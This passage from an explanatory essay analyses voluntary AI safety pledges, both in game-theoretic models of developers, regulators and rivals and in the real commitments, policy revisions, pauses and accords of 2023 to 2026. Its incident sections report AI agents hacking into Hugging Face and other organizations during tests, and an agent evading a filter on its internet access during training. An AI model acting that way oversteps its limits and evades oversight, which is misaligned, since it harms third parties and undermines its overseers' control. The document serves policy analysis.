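(The last two columns match because of the formulas used here, not because of any general rule.)

With very many developers, the result is the same as if the regulator saw nothing. Two developers would each have a loss of 12 if both made an effort of 4, compared with 12.5 without an agreement. But either could cut its own loss to 11.5 by reducing its effort to 3, which would raise the other's loss to 13. They therefore need a pledge that binds them both, with an expected penalty of at least 0.5 for breaking it.

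A pledge by one developer alone doesn't help. If one developer binds itself to an effort of 4, its rival still saves only 1 in regulation for each unit of effort, so it still chooses 3. The developer that pledged has a loss of 13, and its rival has a loss of 11.5.

The shared rule causes this problem. If the regulator could set a separate r for each developer based on that developer's own effort, each would choose 4, as a lone developer does. If the regulator instead based its rules on the least careful developer, two developers could settle at any common effort from 2 to 4. Neither would gain by doing more alone, since the rules wouldn't change, or by doing less, since the rules would get stricter. A binding pledge of 4 by one developer would then bring both to 4, because its rival would do best to match it.

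### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can protect itself by promising an effort of 4 only if its rival does the same. If the rival refuses, both make an effort of 3, and the developer is no worse off for having made the offer. If both sign, each has a loss of 12. This conditional pledge works like the flexible lawyers in the divorce example. Some frontier developers have put conditions about competitors into their pledges.

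With more than two developers, the pledge has to specify how many must join. Suppose there are five, and those that stay out make an effort of 2.4. If three sign and each makes an effort of 4, each has a loss of 13.28, the same as without the pledge. If four sign, each has a loss of 12.64, but the fifth developer has a loss of only 10.72 if it stays out, compared with 12 if it joins. A pledge that takes effect with four signatures will therefore tend to get four. If it takes effect only when all five sign, one refusal leaves everyone with a loss of 13.28, so each has a reason to sign. But any single developer can then block the agreement, including one that doesn't care about lighter rules.

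Rivals have some reason to enforce such a pledge, since one developer's breach makes the others worse off. But they have this reason only while the regulator can still respond. Once the regulator has irrevocably set r = 3, two developers that both dropped from 4 to 2 would each cut their loss from 12 to 10. They would gladly release each other from the pledge, leaving the regulator with a risk of 5. So a pledge about continuing work needs an enforcer outside the industry.

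### Competition for customers

So far, the two developers share a regulator but don't compete for customers. Suppose now that the developer that does more safety work releases its models later and loses 1 in sales to its rival for each extra unit of effort. Each unit still brings a direct benefit of 2 and saves 1 in regulation, but the lost sales cancel the saving in regulation. Each developer therefore chooses s = 2, the regulator responds with r = 4, and each developer has a loss of 14, the same outcome as if the regulator couldn't see their effort.

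A joint pledge of 4 still gives each developer a loss of 12, because sales don't change when efforts are equal. The pledge is now worth 2 to each developer instead of 0.5, but the penalty needed to keep developers to it has also risen from 0.5 to 2. If only one developer pledged, its loss would be 16 and its rival's would fall to 10.

Competition has the opposite effect if customers prefer the safer product. If each extra unit of effort wins 1 in sales, both developers choose an effort of 4 without any pledge. If it wins 2, they choose 5, which is more than is best for them jointly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a similar result for businesses that build products on a supplier's AI model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales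 from its competitors. But the paper's model covers common failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

### Sanctions on those who pledge and defect

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts study two developers racing for a large prize. In every round, a safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and advances faster, but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

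Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a disaster half the time. Let the prize be 100 times the number of rounds a safe race lasts, and ignore the smaller costs and earnings. Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 each per round. If one turns unsafe, it wins the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds, which averages 150 per round, or 75 after allowing for disasters, and the safe developer gets nothing. If both are unsafe, they average 37.5 each. Both would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does.

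For an unsafe developer that is v times as fast as a safe one, this conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). At a speed of 1.5, that gives three regions:

| Chance of disaster | Best for the two developers together | What developers come to do by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

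A regulator that punished all unsafe conduct would help in the middle region, but below 33% it would stop developers from taking risks that benefit them on average. The regulator may not know which region applies, because the risks of a new technology often become clear only after people have adopted it.

The proposed solution lets developers choose whether they can be punished for being unsafe. Before the race, each of the two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledges are binding only if both make them. If one developer then breaks its pledge, a sanction slows that developer down. Either an outside institution or the rival can impose the sanction, but a rival that does so also slows itself down. Developers that decline to pledge can be unsafe without punishment. But most developers willing to pledge will also be unsafe if their rival declines, so declining usually doesn't leave a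 developer racing against a safe rival.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most and occasionally try another at random. When the risk was low, most declined to pledge and acted unsafely. In the lower part of the middle region, most pledged, kept their word and punished those that didn't. At higher risks, most acted safely without pledging.

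When a developer could punish its rival severely while barely slowing itself, sanctions on every developer made safe conduct common even in much of the low-risk region. Voluntary pledges avoided this. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, universal sanctions left a lot of unsafe conduct in the middle region, and pledges left less. But some developers then pledged and cheated, so the pledges still depended on effective punishment. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

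The case for leaving low-risk races alone depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings and harms nobody else. If a 20% chance of disaster also threatened the public, an unsafe race might no longer be best, but developers could still decline the pledge. The model also assumes that the race is so short that the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, and that somebody detects a breach in time to slow the offender. It has only two developers, though its makers expect the same qualitative results with more.

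### Pledges between a supplier and its customer

Developers working on the same product can also need a mutual pledge. In the simple case of Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist and the specialist each earned 3 when each added one unit of safety, and 3.36 when the rules required each to add 1.2.

The generalist and the specialist can't get this result through an informal agreement. If they agree to add 1.2 units each and the generalist does its part first, the specialist would earn 3.36 by keeping the agreement but 3.4 by adding only 1 unit. The generalist would then earn 2.96, less than the 3 it earned without the agreement, so it won't do the extra work. If only one company is bound to add 1.2, it earns 2.96 and the other earns 3.4. One company's pledge doesn't change the other's best choice, as with the two developers facing one regulator.

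A binding agreement could take them much further than 1.2. If each added 2 units, each would earn 4. Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, requiring each to make a small enough increase leaves both better off. The companies would pay for such rules as long as the price was less than their gain. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

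They also prove that a weak rule for the specialist alone can always backfire if the two companies share the revenue. For this to happen, the required safety level has to be slightly below what they would have delivered anyway. In the earlier example, the generalist could stop work because the rule covered only the finished product. If the rule had required the specialist to add at least one unit of its own, the generalist would have had no reason to stop. A company's pledge about its own contribution therefore has different effects from a pledge about the final result.

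The backfiring effect depends on the details of the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that minimum safety levels for either the supplier or its customers raise investment in safety, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. It attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of a simple cost formula and to the fact that they do not directly model the bargaining or the competition among customers. However, their model lets the two companies bargain over how to split the revenue, so the costs and the competition may matter more than the bargaining.

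### When a leader can afford to pause

Developers in a long race can watch one another and change speed, which may let them restrain themselves without any pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot occur while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of disaster never falls, and may rise, as the leader moves further past the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks, though less strongly, with its rival's.

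The firms may both race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves, staying level with the threshold once they are level with each other. If one firm is ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader decides when to hold back and wait.

In one of the paper's examples, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit growth by 2, each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by 1, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms slow to that speed, each loses 1, half of its own contribution to its profit growth, but regains 0.5 because its rival also slows down, for a net loss of 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses 1.

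Fudenberg and Koh compare these sacrifices with the disaster rate the firms would face by racing. If that rate rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

| Disaster rate | What can last if firms respond only to current positions |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

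Suppose the rate is 0.9, the leader is exactly at the threshold, and its rival is slightly behind. The leader can slow to the threshold's speed and let the rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, the pause leads to permanent safety and is worth making. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This loss of only about 1.5% is enough to stop a profit-maximizing leader from pausing.

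A leader that is already far above the threshold may not pause even when its rival is cooperative, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, giving up growth while the danger continued. In some cases it does best to race a little further and then pause, and in others it races forever.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember past conduct. These firms need no binding pledge to pace, because each can respond to a breach by racing. If the danger stays below the level at which slowing down alone would be worthwhile, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm always prefers pacing together to racing together. Both firms pace until one races, and then both race forever. Yet at rates between 0.5 and 1, firms that expect each other to race will race, even though both would prefer to pace together. A mutual pledge could help by changing what each expects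 the other to do.

The threat of renewed racing works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only on release, after a fixed delay. A firm that races secretly during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't erase. With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, while secret racing is worth 0.34 if the rival finds out at once and 0.42 if it never does. Firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.6 units of time, which would give a cheating firm a lead of 0.3 units of capability. They can sustain it with any delay if the disaster rate is above 1, but not with even a short delay if the rate is below 0.5.

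Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal what they are developing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator in each company, such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. For firms in the middle range, a pledge to be watched may be worth more than a pledge to go slowly, because being watched makes the slow pace last.

This assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is, but real developers may disagree about where it is. It also assumes that the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider harm. Their model has no regulator, so it doesn't cover a government that relaxes its rules when firms slow down.

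### Whether rivals slow down too

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn are more hopeful about what one developer can do alone. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes their model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed when more firms are in the race. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused.

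If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first could make private firms more cautious for the same reason. Restricting computing power doesn't always help in this model, because firms with more resources may spend more on safety as well as speed, especially when there are few firms.

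A lone commitment helps in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors but fails for the two developers sharing a regulator. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, its effect depends on what the rival is expected to do after catching up. The difference is partly due to timing. Fudenberg and Koh describe the first model as one in which firms decide once and for all. A rival making that single decision can rely on a committed firm to stay slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's longer race, the rival can use the leader's pause to catch up and then keep racing.

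The other difference is whether a developer has more reason to take care when its rival does. In the running example, each developer's best effort is the same whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that each unit of effort costs a developer 2 in sales, minus 0.5 for each unit of effort its rival makes. A developer then loses fewer sales by going slowly when its rival is slow too, and its best effort is 1 plus half of its rival's. Without a pledge, both make an effort of 2, the regulator sets r = 4, and each has a loss of 16.

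If one developer binds itself to an effort of 4 before the other chooses, the rival raises its effort to 3 and the regulator sets r = 3.25. The pledging developer's loss falls from 16 to 15, and its rival's falls to 11.5. The rival gains more, so each developer might wait for the other to pledge first, but a lone pledge is now worth making. The pledge would do harm if the rival responded by reducing its effort, as the generalist did under the weak rule.

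Han and colleagues' model can't show whether one developer's restraint spreads to others, because in the model an offer to be safe takes effect only once the rival accepts it. Theory alone can't show how real developers would respond either, but a recent experiment gives some evidence.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

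| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

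Even the 90% maximum left players strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points.

The researchers recruited players online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, leaving out the first round of each race. They had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

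The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

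These patterns fit the idea that both restraint and recklessness can spread from one developer to its rivals. But the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't show that one player's move caused the other's. Players couldn't make pledges, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Choosing Safe therefore didn't protect the rival, whereas a developer that slows down may also reduce the danger to its competitors and everyone else.

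## What frontier developers pledged and how governments responded

Unlike the players in that experiment, real developers have made many pledges since 2023. To compare these with the pledges in the running example, we need to know whether each came before the government decided what to do, whether outsiders could check it, what consequences the developer faced for breaking or rewriting it, and what governments did next.

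### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and publishing what the models can and can't do. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

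The pledges came before any binding federal rule, but the White House was already drafting an executive order. President Biden signed it in October 2023, about three months after the companies promised to test their models. The order required developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

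Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits which staff can access the model weights. Each of the 16 companies got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had met the requirement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

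OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but by its other figures, 11 companies scored zero and the rest met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.) Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made images and sound, partly because those whose models produce neither got the points automatically.

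A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret.

A high score doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything either. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies' behavior before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sell them. In the running example, a developer that pledged an effort of 2 would have a perfect record without doing anything it wasn't already going to do. Measuring a pledge's effect requires knowing what the company would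 have done without it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence on this.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

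These commitments set a deadline for each company to publish its framework, so anyone could see whether a company had met it. Several missed it, and no government penalized them. It was much harder to see whether a company followed its framework. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a cautious company could bind itself more tightly than a reckless one that had signed the same text.

Governments then took different approaches. At the Paris summit, where the frameworks were due, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The European Union made a safety framework central to its code of practice for the most capable models, and California made one a legal requirement.

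### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any law required such a document. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. It could change the policy with the approval of its own board.

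Anthropic weakened its promise in steps. In October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections, and said that it would then press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It applied the third level's stricter protections as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them, so the policy did affect what the company did.

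Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals and target dates. One goal was to find ways around Anthropic's own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months before the target date.

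Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has published a report or announced that it met a goal. But Anthropic itself compared its testing with the bug bounty, and it archives goals it has "meaningfully modified" on the same page as goals it completed.

Anthropic drew a lot of criticism for dropping its promise to pause, but suffered no obvious commercial penalty. In November 2026, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors might have paid more or less if it had kept the promise, so we can't tell from this how much dropping it cost the company. But the offering suggests that investors alone don't punish companies severely enough for revising a pledge to make it binding.

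The revision may not have mattered much under California's law either. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic was the first developer to supplement its main policy with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework". He also says, in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. If the state can enforce only this framework, Anthropic can revise its better-known policy without breaking any promise the state could fine it for. Calvin is a critic of the company, but one would expect developers to write weaker commitments under a law that fines them for breaking whatever they have written.

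### OpenAI's provision on competitors

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised not to release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical".

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

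This makes the framework a pledge conditional on what rivals do. In the running example, each developer could see whether its rival had signed, but OpenAI's condition depends on whether another developer's safeguards are "comparable", which OpenAI itself judges. One careless developer is enough to trigger it, however careful the others are. The promise to announce any adjustment is the easiest part to check, and OpenAI can't use the provision secretly without breaking that promise.

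### Whether developers should be free to revise

A framework written in 2023 had to set limits for models nobody had built yet, and some of those limits were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds that had changed since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. A developer that couldn't revise its framework would have to keep using tests it no longer trusted.

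Developers also point out that their rivals may not stop. If one careful company pauses and the others continue, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes an international version of this argument. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Calvin's list includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei writes in his essay that a company that is behind can still pull others towards better practices, with less force.

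Critics reply that there is nearly always a rival that won't stop, so a promise to pause only when rivals do, or only from a clear lead, may never apply. The timing of some revisions also looks bad. A company that was simply learning would find some of its promises too weak and others too strict, and it would have no reason to discover that a promise was too strict just before it became hard to keep. However, Anthropic says it made its safety and security standards stricter in late 2026.

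The argument from learning is a good reason to let a developer change its tests, but a weaker reason to let it lower the protection it promised. The argument from rivals is relevant to the level of protection, but a developer could address it by stating in advance what rivals would have to do to release it from its promise, and letting someone else decide whether they had done it. No developer's framework appears to do both. OpenAI's provision states the condition but leaves the decision to OpenAI.

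### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported that month. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organizations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

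As far as public accounts show, the companies paused because of these incidents, not because a published threshold required it. Outsiders could do little to check the pauses while they lasted. Each company also chose how long to pause, so ending a pause early would have broken no rule.

A developer loses at least some time by pausing, so these pauses are better evidence of its concern than a new policy document would be. But a regulator can't tell from them what the developer will do next time.

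### The pledge to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could verify that it followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called on governments to require the same of other developers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's pledge apparently prompted OpenAI's without a regulator's involvement.

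The pledge left open what the evaluators could publish, which turned out to be the hard part. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over this in negotiations because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, company computers, office space and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

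Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level, assigned to review one chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic chooses them, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

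METR has already produced findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and it attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A regulator could use this estimate even if it doubted everything Anthropic wrote about itself. The pledge does what an inspector does in the running example, and it can also make other pledges easier to enforce.

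### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
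- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether it works.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer resembles the evaluator pledge but requires less, since it mentions neither employee-like access nor publication. The Accord doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore pass by choosing a lenient auditor, and the public might never see the report. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

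The Accord creates no regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and breaking it carries no legal penalty. Any pressure to keep it exists because breaking it would be embarrassing, and perhaps because the companies made their promise to a president who can make life difficult for them in other ways.

The Accord looks a little like the bargain in which a developer offers more effort in return for no intervention, but in the passages that Republic World quotes, the government promises nothing in return. The text also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. Because the companies can't be sure that complying will bring them lighter rules, that hope gives them only a weak reason to comply.

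### Anthropic's winter delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not an incident. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

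This was nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A developer that pauses without having promised to shows that it sometimes wants to pause, but a regulator can't count on it to do so again.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post also gives a reason to believe Anthropic, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's staff might also be able to see whether training has started, so the claim that nobody can check is probably too strong, though everyone else would still have to wait for METR to publish what it saw.

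The delay didn't visibly hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9% that day. But the company was about to join an important stock index, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches adds that the products on sale that autumn had come out as planned.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly fits the theory's prediction that competing developers will do more if their rivals have to do it too.

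His essay also proposes a wider law, with compulsory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block dangerous training. He describes Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily. The company is therefore acting before Congress decides, and the public can see what it does where METR can publish. It's too early to know how Congress will respond.

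### What moved governments

The pledges may have held off regulation or become the template for it, or governments may have responded mainly to incidents and politics. The evidence best supports the view that politics largely decided whether a government made rules, while the pledges shaped what those rules contained.

The best evidence that pledges can replace rules comes from Washington. In September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, a meeting between the president and the leaders of the largest developers produced a voluntary document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All the major American developers signed it, and surveys of environmental programmes found that voluntary action reduces demand for new laws most when a whole industry takes part.

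Developers have also asked governments to accept voluntary measures in place of rules. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California passed its law the following month anyway. Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the bill had some good provisions but wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. thezvi later reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now opposes broad federal override of state law.

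This reading is doubtful because a pledge can forestall a rule only if the government would otherwise have adopted one, and President Trump had publicly rejected AI guardrails about two weeks before the Accord. The most prominent bill to fail before the Accord was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, four months after the Seoul commitments. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, not that developers were already doing enough.

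A safety pledge may also be worth making even if regulators ignore it, because it can help a developer attract good staff. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

The laws themselves contain evidence that the developers' pledges became a template for regulation. According to the findings at the start of California's 2025 law, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Before the pledges of 2023 and 2024, no developer had a framework for the state laws or the European code to copy. Biden's executive order may also have contributed, because it used the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that the three states later adopted.

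This is closer to the ratchet effect than to pre-emption, but the effect was mild because the American laws let each developer decide how much safety to promise. A developer that had already published a framework lost little, while its less careful rivals had to take on the same duty. That may be why Anthropic supported the California law, though Amodei counts that support among the choices that had some downside for the company.

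**Incidents and politics.** The events of 2026 show what incidents did and didn't bring about:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois's governor signs the third state law on safety frameworks |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organizations during tests |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
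| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development and promises embedded evaluators |
| September 25 | The United States announces a channel with China for reporting AI incidents |
| September 29 | President Trump and six companies sign the Accord |
| September 30 | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers |

Hawley's investigation is plainly a response to the attack. The Accord probably is too, at least in part, because it asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Amodei also gave the attack as one of his two reasons for writing the September essay, so it may have influenced the government through the pledge as well as directly. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is weaker evidence of a response to the attack, since Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

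Incidents alone didn't produce binding rules in these months. All three state laws came before the July attack, and the federal response consisted of investigations, a channel to China and a voluntary accord. Public alarm may have made a law easier to pass, but it evidently wasn't enough to persuade an administration that didn't want one.

The repeal of Biden's executive order is the clearest sign of the power of politics. The order introduced a duty to report test results in October 2023, and that duty ended in January 2025 because the country had elected a different president. Over the same period, the companies' White House commitments stayed the same and the models became more capable.
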